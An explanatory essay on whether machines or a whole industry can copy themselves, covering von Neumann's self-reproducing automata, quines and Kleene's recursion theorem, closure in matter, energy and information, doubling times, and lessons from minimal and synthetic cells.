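# Self-Replicating Machines and the Feasibility of a Closed Industrial Loop

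## What does it mean for industry to copy itself?

A self-replicating machine is one that can build a working copy of itself. The practical question is whether a whole industry, rather than a single robot, can copy itself, because no complicated machine comes from just one other machine.

About 70% of the world's steel comes from the blast furnace route, which uses roughly 1,370 kg of iron ore, 780 kg of coal, 270 kg of limestone and 125 kg of scrap per tonne, according to *#steelFacts* (2026) from worldsteel, the industry's trade body. The mill casts the liquid metal into slabs and billets and rolls these into plate, bar and beams. Beams can go straight into buildings, but much of the other steel goes to fabrication plants. There, machine tools, which are powered machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes and milling machines, turn it into finished components, as the encyclopedia entry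 *Machine Tools* describes. The trade calls them mother machines, and Gear Technology's *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines* repeats an old workshop saying that you can make a Bridgeport (a common milling machine) on a Bridgeport. The saying isn't literally true, since a milling machine cannot cast its own iron or wind its own motor. But machine tools as a group cut the parts of new machine tools, as well as the gears and shafts for the excavators that dig the ore, the crushers that break it and the rolling mills that flatten the steel.

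So the chain loops back on itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that steel mills need steel, making machinery takes machinery, and producing energy takes energy. The chain also branches, because the excavator needs tyres, hydraulic oil, wiring and a control chip, each with its own suppliers. A product's supply web is all the industries that feed one another, directly or indirectly, in making it. A closed industrial loop would be a set of mines, plants, machines and controllers that together produce everything needed to maintain and copy the set. Nobody has built one that runs without people, and it is an open question how much of present-day industry such a loop would have to contain.

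The novelist Samuel Butler was probably the first to write about self-replicating machines, in his essay "Darwin among the machines", according to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017). In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann turned the idea into a scientific problem by asking what logical organization a machine would need in order to reproduce. Space engineers had a more practical motive. Sending workers and equipment to the Moon is very expensive, and a factory that expanded itself using lunar soil would save most of the freight. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, made a first attempt at the engineering in *Self-replicating systems* (1980). A summer study the same year sketched a complete lunar factory, described in NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982).

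AI has recently revived the question. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the fact that today's economy can manufacture any number of tools but not workers. If AI could do the work that people do, including operating a robot, factories could make workers too. Growth would then be limited by how fast physical capital can reproduce itself, which is the starting point of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

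### Copies made from what?

A formal definition of replication is short. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) uses a function G that gives the machines which result when a set of machines M works on a set of resources R. A set of machines M₀ is self-replicating if there is some set of resources R₀ for which

G(M₀, R₀) = M₀.

The definition's only restriction on the input resources, R₀, is that they must not include any of the machines that come out. R₀ could be raw rock or nearly finished machines.

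The NASA team showed how much depends on this by describing a row of identical industrial robots, each complete except for one missing fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up, so there are now two working robots. The example even passes the safeguard, if a robot without its fuse does not yet count as a machine. Yet nearly all the difficult work of making the second robot was done before the "reproduction" began. At the other extreme, the team imagined a device that could copy itself out of a hot gas of mixed atoms. They concluded that reproduction is a matter of degree, which depends on how much order a system can bring to the material around it. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) still calls the current notion of self-replication highly informal.

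For engineering purposes, a self-replicating system is a machine or group of machines that can make a working copy of itself from specified inputs. Every claim of self-replication should therefore name its inputs. Three different claims fit this definition, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The easiest definition of self-replication to satisfy is assembly from finished parts. Von Neumann's first model works this way. His machine is surrounded by spare parts. It picks one up, checks it against its instructions, and either throws it back or adds it to the copy, until the duplicate is complete. The machine doesn't have to make the parts, which are already fairly sophisticated objects.

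The next case is a factory that makes its own parts but buys its materials. In September 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would build other robots, with about 100 supervisors on staff. Freitas and Zachary (1981) cited it as a sign of where automation was heading. Robots that build robots from purchased metal still depend on mines, smelters and power stations.

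The hardest claim is that an industry can make everything from ore and sunlight, including the mines and smelters. Only such an industry would be a closed industrial loop. Ford's River Rouge complex, begun outside Detroit in 1918, made cars from raw materials but did not copy itself. Ford shipped in ore, limestone and coal from his own mines and quarries, and the site made its own iron, steel, glass and engines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit it with nearly complete closure in the manufacture of cars. But the complex turned out cars, tractors and some naval vessels, and a plant that starts from ore is still not replicating unless its output includes plants.

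NASA's team roughly estimated how far apart these claims are by comparing the lengths of the shortest programs that could direct the copying. They quoted about 10⁶ bits for von Neumann's later, purely mathematical machine and estimated up to about 10¹² bits for a lunar factory that starts from raw soil. The comparison is crude because one is a pattern on a grid and the other is a factory that nobody has designed in detail, so the millionfold gap is best read as meaning only that the factory is very much harder.

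By the definition used here, a network of specialized factories has copied itself when there is twice as much of all of it, wherever the new pieces are. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) avoids the term "self-replicator", which it takes to mean a complete set of equipment in one place that builds another complete set somewhere else. Real industries do not grow like that. For example, one site makes the chips for all the others and expands when they need more. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) similarly says that in an AI-run industry a single robot probably could not copy itself, but a large collection of factories, each making parts for the others' machines, might do so collectively.

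### Closure

A system's closure is the degree to which it can supply what is needed to copy itself. Engineers measure closure separately for matter, energy and information, because a system can be closed in one but not the others.

Matter closure means that a system can produce every material and part it consists of. Humans fall slightly short of this because they have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make in their own bodies. By analogy, engineers use the term "vitamin parts" for the things a replicating system must import, usually light and complex ones such as microchips, precision instruments and ball bearings. Preliminary studies of non-replicating systems for manufacturing in space estimated that vitamin parts would make up 4–10% of what was needed.

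Energy closure means the system can generate enough power, in the right form, for its own construction. A factory that made all its own parts but drew its power from an outside station would lack energy closure.

Information closure means that the system can direct all of its own processes. A lunar factory that dug, smelted and assembled everything on site, while operators on Earth steered its robots by radio, would have material closure but almost no information closure. Freitas and Merkle hold that computer viruses already prove full information closure possible for artificial systems. A virus does prove that a program can carry complete instructions for its own copying, but their conclusion seems hasty, because a virus runs on a computer that people built and maintain, and it doesn't have to handle the physical problems of running a smelter, such as a cracked furnace lining.

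Besides being able to make each part, the system has to make enough of them, and fast enough to keep up with its growth and wear.

A closed industrial loop has no outside supplier, so it must dig its ore and catch sunlight with equipment it made itself. It still takes in ore and sunlight and gives off slag and waste heat, so it is neither a perpetual motion machine nor an isolated system, which in physics exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. An isolated system could not go on copying itself. Turning scattered, oxidized ore into ordered machinery lowers entropy locally, and the second law of thermodynamics permits that only if entropy rises by at least as much somewhere else. The amounts of material and energy involved are large. According to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), steelmakers used about 21 gigajoules of energy for each tonne of crude steel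 in 2024.

### With people and without them

A simple argument that closure of this kind is possible is that it already exists. Freitas and Merkle quote this argument about the factories of the United States, which as a system can clearly produce more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" The world economy is a cleaner example, since a single country imports so much. The world as a whole imports nothing, and every mine, mill and chip plant in it came out of earlier mines, mills and plants.

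Critics object that this economy includes people, whom factories do not make. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might some day abolish ageing, so that a fixed population could run the factories forever, but this is too speculative to support a point about manufacturing. Their better reply is that an economy which produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. That is a reasonable definition, and it supports the conclusion that closure in matter and energy breaks no law of nature and needs no undiscovered technology.

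The existing economy shows that an industrial loop staffed by people can be closed at the size of the whole world. It does not show whether machines could do all the work, or whether a much smaller loop could be closed. People in industry weld, carry, inspect and repair as well as give orders. More than 6 million people work for the steel industry, by worldsteel's count, and each of those jobs supports about eight others elsewhere. Replacing people with robots would remove some industries from the loop, since robots need no farms or houses, but it would add others, because the loop would then have to make the robots and the computers that run them. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

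Many mixtures are possible between the two cases. For the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary considered remote control by workers on Earth, routine operation by computer under human supervision, and even a crew living inside the factory to help it reproduce. For industry on Earth, Forethought expects a period in which AI systems direct human labourers, before robots take over the physical tasks as well. Anyone who claims that a system "replicates itself" should therefore say who, if anyone, is helping.

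### Doubling

A replicating system starts from a seed, the initial set of equipment from which the rest grows. The seed might build a separate second factory, which Freitas and Zachary call replication, or enlarge itself, which they call growth. The difference hardly matters for total output. The important measure is the doubling time, the time a growing stock of machines takes to become twice as large. It equals 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate, so a stock that grows at 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

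The reason people care so much about this number fits on one line:

2¹⁰ = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,024.

Ten doublings multiply the amount of equipment by about a thousand. A 100-ton seed, the size NASA's team assumed, would become about 102,400 tons, and ten more doublings would multiply that by about a thousand again.

Human-staffed industry doubles slowly. According to worldsteel, world steel output rose from 189 million tonnes in 1950 to 1,849 million in 2025, doubling about every 23 years. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take more than two centuries. Even in the fastest five-year period, from 1950 to 1955, output grew at a rate that would double it in just under ten years.

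These figures are a poor guide to what the machines could do, because nobody has been running the economy to copy itself as fast as possible. Binder notes that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the remainder on replacing worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no workers to staff them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes the US economy as making too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal compared with an economy set up for the fastest growth. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, so two centuries of growth would take ten years.

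Doubling also multiplies the demand for whatever a system cannot make. If the 100-ton seed has to import only 5% of the mass of each new machine, it will have needed about 5,100 tons of vitamin parts by the tenth doubling, some fifty times its original weight. In the lunar industry planned by Metzger and colleagues, even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch from Earth within a few decades of exponential growth, so the industry would have to start making its own.

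## Is there a logical obstacle to a machine building its own copy?

Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but there is an old logical argument that a machine cannot copy itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another machine needs a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work, so it ought to be more complicated than its product. Machines that build machines should then get simpler with each generation, until the last one can build nothing. Von Neumann called this kind of complication "degenerative" in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that his colleague Arthur Burks assembled from lectures given in 1949 and an unfinished manuscript. He thought nobody understood living things well enough to learn from them where the argument fails, so he looked for the answer in machines that he could specify completely.

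The objection gets sharper when one asks where the machine keeps its plan. If the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan has to include a plan of the plan, which has to include a plan of that, without end. Von Neumann met a version of this problem in actual numbers. Suppose a machine fills a rectangle of α × β cells on a grid. Its description has to give the state of every cell, plus six numbers for size and position, with a punctuation mark after each entry. That takes at least

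2αβ + 12

cells, which is more than twice the size of the machine. A description in this form cannot fit inside the thing it describes.

### One description, used twice

Von Neumann's way out was a description that leaves itself out. His machine has three working parts and a tape:

- A is a universal constructor, a machine that can build any object in a specified class when given a description of it and the parts.
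- B is a copier. It takes any description tape and makes another like it.
- C is a controller, which switches A and B on and off in the right order.
- T is a tape that describes A + B + C but does not describe T.

C first has B copy the tape, then gives one copy to A, which follows it as instructions and builds a new A + B + C. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and separates it from the parent. This turns one A + B + C + T into two, but Burks points out in a note that A uses up the tape it reads, so B has to make an extra copy if the parent is to keep one.

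The regress never starts, because the tape does not have to describe itself. B copies the tape for the new machine, and it can copy a tape of any length without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can copy its own blueprints. Von Neumann also denied that the argument was circular, because he had defined A, B and C to work for any machine X before he chose A + B + C as X.

The same trick works in a sentence:

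Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with the same line again. The words in quotation marks are the tape. Printed bare, they become the new instruction, and printed in quotation marks they become the new tape. They never have to contain a quotation of themselves. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and in the language Python two lines are enough:

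```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text, s. The second prints s with a quoted copy of s inserted in the middle.

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved something more general in 1938, before there were electronic computers to run such programs. Number all possible programs, and write φₑ for whatever program e computes. Kleene's recursion theorem covers any computable rule f that turns every program into another program. For each such rule there is a program e that behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

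φₑ = φ_f(e)

Let f(y) be the program that only prints y. The theorem gives a program e that does the same thing as f(e), so e prints itself. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives self-reproducing machines from the theorem this way.

The proof also uses one text twice, as a program and as the data it runs on. Let s(m) be the program that runs program m on its own number m, applies f to the result, and runs what comes out. The rule s is computable, so some program t computes it. Let e = s(t). Program e runs t on t's own number, which gives s(t), or e again. It then applies f and runs f(e), as the theorem requires. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) remarks that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program.

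*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats von Neumann's machine as another direct consequence of the theorem, with f(x) now meaning "build the machine that x describes". The logic is right, but the paper omits the condition that the constructor must be one of the things it can build. The theorem is about programs, and every computer can print text, whereas a constructor can build only some things. Freitas and Merkle report a warning from the researcher Barry McMullin that a supposedly "universal" constructor does not automatically meet this condition. For example, a lathe that can only turn shapes up to 30 centimetres long cannot make its own one-metre bed.

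### Floating parts and a grid of cells

In von Neumann's first design, the machine floats in an unlimited supply of spare parts. Burks called this the kinematic model because it deals with movement and contact but ignores force and energy. He reconstructed the parts list from listeners' notes on lectures given in 1948. It had only eight kinds of part: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine could identify a part by testing it, since a girder does not pass on a signal and a muscle shortens when stimulated. The tape was a chain of girders, with a side piece attached for each 1 and none for each 0.

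It is hard to prove anything about floating girders, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead. Von Neumann's cellular automaton is an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of states, and it builds another by extending an arm into blank territory and setting the cells there one at a time. The new pattern stays inert until it is finished, because active half-built parts would interfere with the work. The parent then sends it a starting signal.

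The grid made a rigorous treatment possible, but nothing on it can simply move. Von Neumann noted that shifting a machine to a new position would be about as complex as reproducing it. He stopped work on the manuscript in 1953 and never finished the design, though Burks showed how to complete it.

Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili built the first full implementation of von Neumann's design in 1994, using a slightly extended rule that lets signals cross. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes how the machine scans its tape several times, first to find where the new tape should go and how long it is, then to copy it, and then to build from it. The body has 6,329 cells and the tape 145,315, and making one copy takes about 63 billion ticks. The designers had not seen it finish when they published. Faster simulation methods later cut the wait to minutes,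 and in 2008 William Buckley published self-copying machines that work under the original 29-state rule. Anyone can now watch such a machine copy itself, so the logical point no longer rests on a proof that few people have checked. But Pesavento warned that these machines have no tolerance for faults, which makes them poor models of living things.

### Copying with less machinery

Von Neumann asked what kind of organization is *sufficient* for self-reproduction. The computer scientist Edgar Codd reduced the number of cell states from 29 to 8, but his machine was still as complex as a digital computer. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, asked what is *necessary* and showed that self-reproduction does not require universal construction.

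Langton's machine is a square loop with an arm, and it fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. Eight signals circulate inside the loop. Six lengthen the arm by one cell each, and the other two make it turn a corner. Since all four sides of the loop are alike, the machine needs instructions for only one side and one corner, which it repeats four times. Where the arm leaves the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy stays in the parent, and the other travels down the arm, where it directs the construction of the new loop and then becomes part of its program. The whole process takes 151 ticks.

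Self-replication is easy to fake on a grid, because the grid's rules can do the copying. Under one simple rule, a single "on" cell soon turns into five separate "on" cells, though the first cell hasn't built anything. Langton therefore required the parent to direct the work itself, and to use its stored information both as instructions and as data to copy. His loop meets these requirements, but it can build only more loops, and he made it fit partly by rewriting the grid's rules so that each signal did more. This is a milder form of the problem with NASA's robots that lacked only a fuse, since in both cases the machine can be simpler because its surroundings do more of the work.

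Von Neumann doubted that a machine could copy itself by examining its own parts instead of reading a stored description. Inspecting a working machine means prodding its parts to see how they respond, which may set off other parts and change the machine being copied. A description on tape is inert, so reading it avoids this problem. He also suspected that direct self-copying would lead to paradoxes like Richard's, in which a definition refers to a list of definitions that ought to include it.

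*Automation self-reference* (Laing, 1977) gives a counterexample, a machine that starts with no description of itself and still reproduces. In one of Laing's schemes, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the machine first builds a small analyser, which moves over the machine and reports the type and position of every component. The machine then builds its duplicate from that report. No single part has to process the whole machine at once, because the analyser examines it piece by piece.

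Self-inspection looks much less attractive for real machinery. The inspector has to reach the inside of every component, and the machine may have to stay still during the inspection. Self-inspection also passes on whatever has happened to the parent, so a factory that followed this method literally would reproduce the wear in its bearings. A stored drawing avoids that because it gives the bearing's intended size. Even so, *Who Needs Genomes?*, by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, treats the specific benefits of a stored description as an unsettled question.

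### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann thought the old objection held for simple machines but not for complicated ones. Machines below some critical size can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equals or superiors, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that, with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts was "in the millions", but he admitted that he had no good estimate and could not yet define complication properly.

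This is far more than copying alone requires, since Langton's loop copies itself in 150 cells. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that von Neumann regarded bare self-copying as trivial, since crystals do it, and that his threshold was for machines that can evolve, meaning they can pass on changes to their offspring.

His design allows this. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any further machine, the system makes a D every time it copies itself, as a replicating factory might make cars or tractors on the side. A random change to A, B or C will usually stop reproduction, but a change to the part of the tape that describes D produces offspring with a different D, which they pass on to their own offspring. Machines can therefore have more complicated descendants, which the old argument had ruled out.

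A later theory defines the threshold exactly by assigning each machine a "generation rank", a measure of its capacity to produce offspring that can themselves reproduce. In most cases rank falls with every generation. The fall is avoidable if and only if the first machine's rank reaches a certain value, from which one can calculate the least information needed to specify such a machine. The theory's worked example is a simulated robot arm with two joints that assembles another arm from its components. Without error correction, each arm is slightly less accurate than its parent, and reproduction fails after some generations. Adding sensors and feedback corrects the errors, and reproduction succeeds. Because these machines need error correction to keep reproducing, von Neumann's threshold, which he stated as a number of parts, may measure the wrong thing.

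### Do the laws of physics allow accurate copies?

The designer of a grid like von Neumann's chooses its laws. The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that under the real laws of quantum mechanics, accurate self-reproduction would be impossible unless those laws were specially tailored to it. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) objects that von Neumann's grid cannot answer Wigner's argument because it has no connection with actual physics. She replies with constructor theory, a framework she has developed with the physicist David Deutsch, which expresses every law of physics as a statement about which transformations are possible and which are not.

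A constructor is anything that brings about a transformation and keeps its ability to do so again. A catalyst is a rough example, and so is a robot. No real constructor is perfect, so the definition of "possible" allows for that. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain the ability. Self-reproduction is then the task

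N → S + W,

performed by S itself, where N is raw material and W is waste. N must contain neither S nor anything that can build S. Marletto goes further and allows only simple ingredients in effectively unlimited supply, such as water, light and small molecules, which excludes nearly finished robots.

She then considers "no-design" laws, which have no design for living things built into them. Under these laws, simple ingredients acting on each other never produce an accurate constructor for anything complicated. Her example is a car factory in a broad sense, one that includes every process from raw materials to finished car. Car factories do not occur in nature, so this one must break its task into smaller and smaller steps until it reaches steps that happen by themselves, such as aluminium oxidizing in air. It needs a recipe that specifies the order of the steps. The factory also wears out,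 so it must renew itself before it fails. It can rebuild its machinery by following the recipe, but neither the factory nor the laws of physics contain a recipe for the recipe, so it has to copy the recipe blindly, one symbol at a time. Accurate copying requires error correction, which requires digital symbols, because on a continuous scale every value is allowed and a slightly wrong one cannot be recognized as an error.

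Von Neumann showed that a constructor plus a copied description is enough for self-reproduction. Marletto concludes that under no-design laws, *accurate* self-reproduction requires this design, and that such laws permit accurate self-reproduction provided they allow digital information and there is enough time and energy. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the result and suggests experiments on its central claim, though these would not verify constructor theory as a whole.

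Marletto's argument is about a world where errors build up. Laing's self-inspecting machine is not an exception to it, because his system is deterministic and discrete, so errors do not build up in it. Marletto gives the example of a scanner that tries to reproduce a bacterium point by point. Without a recipe specifying what the bacterium should be like, the scanner cannot distinguish errors from features.

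"Possible" here means only that no law of physics would stop someone with enough knowledge. A closed industrial loop could be possible in this sense even if nobody ever learned how to design one.

### The half of the problem von Neumann set aside

Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the elementary parts as given, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The difficulty of the remaining half depends heavily on the choice of parts, and *From Idea to Reality* quotes his advice that they should be "neither too large nor too small". A closed industrial loop would also need descriptions of the mines, furnaces and machine shops that produce its parts.

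Von Neumann also put off dealing with energy, thinking he might later add a battery to the list of parts. Nothing on his grid wears out. Marletto includes wear but requires only that the machine rebuild itself before it fails. Whether a real factory could do that fast enough depends on how quickly its machines break and how long replacements take to make.

None of this work gives a speed or a size for a physical machine. Pesavento and Nobili's replicator has about 150,000 cells and takes 63 billion ticks to copy itself, but a tick has no set length in seconds and a cell has no physical size or weight. Von Neumann described his results as existence theorems and did not claim that his constructions were the best or the smallest.

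He deliberately excluded the question he found most intriguing, which was why living things have the working parts they do, often very large molecules, and how simpler pieces make up those parts.

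## What do living cells show about self-replication?

The large molecules that von Neumann wondered about are mainly proteins and nucleic acids, and a cell makes its own. The parts of his scheme also have close counterparts in the cell. The genome is the stored description. Some enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) copy its DNA without interpreting it, and others transcribe its genes into short-lived working copies made of RNA. Ribosomes are the fabricators. Each is a cluster of more than 50 proteins and three strands of RNA that moves along a working copy and links amino acids into a protein in the order the copy specifies. Metabolism is both refinery and power plant, a network of enzymes that turns food into amino acids and other building blocks and recharges ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell.

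### Three parts lists

The shortest parts list belongs to JCVI-syn3.0, an artificial strain with 473 genes that biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute built in 2016. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of ruminants, and disrupted its genes at random to find out which ones it could do without (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019, *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*).

Testing genes one at a time was not enough to show which genes the cell needs, because when two genes do the same job, the cell can lose either but not both. Existing data and biological knowledge were not enough either. The team's first design, which was based on them, did not produce a living cell, according to *Trimming the genomic fat*. Even in the version that worked, the precise functions of 149 genes were unknown. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*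 still puts the unexplained share at about 15%.

The strain with the fewest genes, syn3.0, doubles in two to three hours, while its parent strain doubles in about one. Putting 19 genes back and removing two others gave syn3A, which doubles in about two hours and keeps a regular round shape.

The table compares these cells with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and with *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic microbe that is among the most abundant organisms in the ocean.

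| Cell | Genes | Doubling time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3.0 | 473 | 2–3 hours | A rich broth of sugar, amino acids, fats, vitamins and parts of nucleic acids |
| JCVI-syn3A | 493 | About 2 hours | The same |
| *E. coli* | About 4,600 (protein-coding only) | 20 minutes at best | Sugar and mineral salts, though it grows faster on a rich broth |
| *Prochlorococcus* | About 1,700 | A day or more | Light, water, carbon dioxide and mineral salts |

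The cells in every row contain nearly the same chemical elements. They consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur, with smaller amounts of potassium, magnesium, calcium, iron and a few other metals. Photosynthesis requires extra amounts of some metals, such as magnesium for chlorophyll and manganese for splitting water.

The main difference is the form in which the elements arrive. *Prochlorococcus* takes in carbon as carbon dioxide and builds every amino acid, fat and vitamin itself, while the minimal cell takes in most of these ready-made. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* notes that mycoplasmas lack the pathways for making essential metabolites and import complex nutrients instead, and that 18% of syn3.0's genome serves the membrane those nutrients have to cross. Wild mycoplasmas get these nutrients,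 already processed, from their host animal.

A short parts list can mean low closure, because importing more parts shortens the list. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) cites an estimate of 151 genes for a minimal artificial cell, but that count leaves out the enzymes for making small molecules such as lipids. A long list doesn't guarantee closure either. *E. coli* has more than twice as many genes as *Prochlorococcus* and still needs something else to make its sugar. Many of its genes let it live on different foods and in different places, and a replicator with a steady supply of one food could do without those abilities.

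### The ribosome's speed limit

A cell cannot keep doubling unless its ribosomes double too, and only ribosomes can make ribosomal protein. Suppose the proteins of one ribosome contain *n* amino acids and a ribosome links *k* of them per second. A ribosome that did nothing else would make the proteins for another one in

t = n / k

seconds. For *E. coli*, *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* puts *n* at about 7,400 and *k* at 21, which gives roughly 350 seconds, or six minutes. Starting with more ribosomes does not help, because each one adds as much to the job as it adds to the workforce.

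Real bacteria are slower. The fastest known, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in a little under ten minutes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cell division at record speed*. One reason is that only about a third of a bacterium's ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes, as the biophysicist Jamie Williamson estimates in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. Another is that the finished parts take time to come together, which *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates adds five or six minutes in *E. coli*.

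Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, calculated what the rest of the cell costs by adding it piece by piece to a simplified model. Ribosomal proteins alone double in 362 seconds. If the cell also has to make its own amino acids through a chain of *L* reactions, the time becomes

t = n / k + L × (m / q),

where *m* is the number of amino acids in one enzyme and *q* is the number it processes per second. The ratio *m*/*q* is the time an enzyme takes to process as much material as it contains, which is three seconds in the model. Two hundred reactions therefore add 600 seconds. The complete model cell doubles in 936 seconds on a rich medium and 2,474 seconds on a minimal one, where it must make all its building blocks. In this model, then, greater closure makes the cell about 2.6 times slower.

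The same sum should roughly apply to a chain of industrial plants. Each stage the loop needs would add the time its equipment takes to process its own weight in material.

Cells can avoid some bottlenecks. *E. coli* copies its DNA in two directions at once, at about 1,000 letters per second in each direction. Copying all 4.6 million letters takes nearly 40 minutes, twice the cell's shortest doubling time. The cell can still divide that quickly because it starts the next copy before finishing the last one, so daughter cells inherit chromosomes that are already partly copied.

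Living cells can also replicate very slowly. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest bacterial doubling time at about 500 seconds, and doubling times in extreme environments at almost eight orders of magnitude more, on the order of a thousand years.

### Errors and wear

Cells copy their genetic instructions very accurately. Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (*Evolution of a minimal cell*, 2023) measured 3.25 × 10⁻⁸ errors per DNA letter per generation in a minimal cell, the highest rate recorded for any cellular organism. Its genome has about 543,000 letters, so even this cell makes about one error per 57 copies of the genome. Its designers had removed eight DNA-repair genes, yet it made no more errors than the strain it came from, perhaps because that strain's error rate was already high.

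Ribosomes are much less accurate than the enzymes that copy DNA, and typically get about one amino acid in several thousand wrong. A cell can tolerate these errors because a faulty protein does not alter the genome, so the cell can break the protein down and make another. *A quantitative estimation of the global translational activity* calculates that in growing yeast, just under half of all protein synthesis replaces protein the cell has broken down, and the rest goes into growth.

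Natural selection gives cells another defence against copying errors, one that would be hard to reproduce in factories. Stripping the genome cut the minimal cell's fitness by more than half, but its descendants regained nearly all of the loss in 2,000 generations, or about 300 days. Some copying errors improved fitness, and selection spread them through populations of more than ten million cells while the less fit lines died out. Selecting among ten million lunar factories in this way would be impractical, so a large replicating machine would have to catch harmful errors before it built them into anything.

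### Building a cell from purified parts

Nobody has yet used purified molecules to build a cell that can keep copying itself. Many attempts start from the PURE system, a test-tube mixture that makes proteins from DNA. It contains *E. coli* ribosomes, 36 other proteins, small molecules, and transfer RNAs, which carry amino acids to the ribosome.

Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026), in *PURE makes PURE*, got the mixture to produce all 36 of those proteins in a single reaction. They purified the products, combined them with fresh ribosomes, and found that the new mixture also made protein. But 350 micrograms of the original proteins had yielded only 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8%. At that yield, repeated copying would soon reduce the system to almost nothing. It is also uncertain whether all 36 new proteins work, because ribosome stocks are often contaminated with a few of the old ones.

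The most lifelike attempt so far to build a cell from scratch is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. It is a fatty bubble containing DNA and proteins. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, it copies its DNA, grows by fusing with smaller "feeder" bubbles, and splits when proteins crowd onto its membrane and bend it. The feeder bubbles supply sugar, fats, enzymes, transfer RNA and complete ribosomes.

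SpudCells falter after about five divisions, possibly because their borrowed ribosomes become too diluted or because they fail to inherit all their genes. The genome is spread over seven circles of DNA that the cell has no machinery to sort, and after five generations only about 30% of cells had the full set. "We're pretty far away from something that's fully self-replicating," the bioengineer Michael Jewett says in Youmshajekian (2026), *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*.

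Researchers have made other parts work separately. *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs* reports a mixture that keeps itself supplied with transfer RNA, and *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* describes a system that both copies DNA and makes membrane fats. The ribosome is the hardest part. Its larger half alone has 35 components, and when PURE makes dozens of proteins at once, each is too dilute for them to assemble. *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates* reports partly assembled versions of that half.

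Simulation is further ahead. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) modelled syn3A through a full cycle of growth, DNA copying and division. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that simulating a 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times slower than the real cell, and that the simulated cycle length was within two minutes of the real cell's on average.

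This simulation is impressive evidence that people can account for a complete replicator in detail, but weaker evidence that they could design one. The model does not simulate individual atoms, and the team used measurements of real cells to guide it throughout, including images that constrained how the simulated cell grew.

### From cells to machines

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the boldest version of the argument from biology. It describes algae as solar-powered, self-replicating factories about a micron wide that can double in less than a day. It also likens ribosomes to a universal 3D printer, at least for the building blocks of life. Ribosomes make only proteins, but those proteins can make other things, such as bone and wood.

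A photosynthetic microbe has closure in matter, energy and information at once. Unlike the world economy, it uses common elements and needs no help from people. Self-replication from simple inputs therefore doesn't require a planet-sized system, human supervision, or decades per copy.

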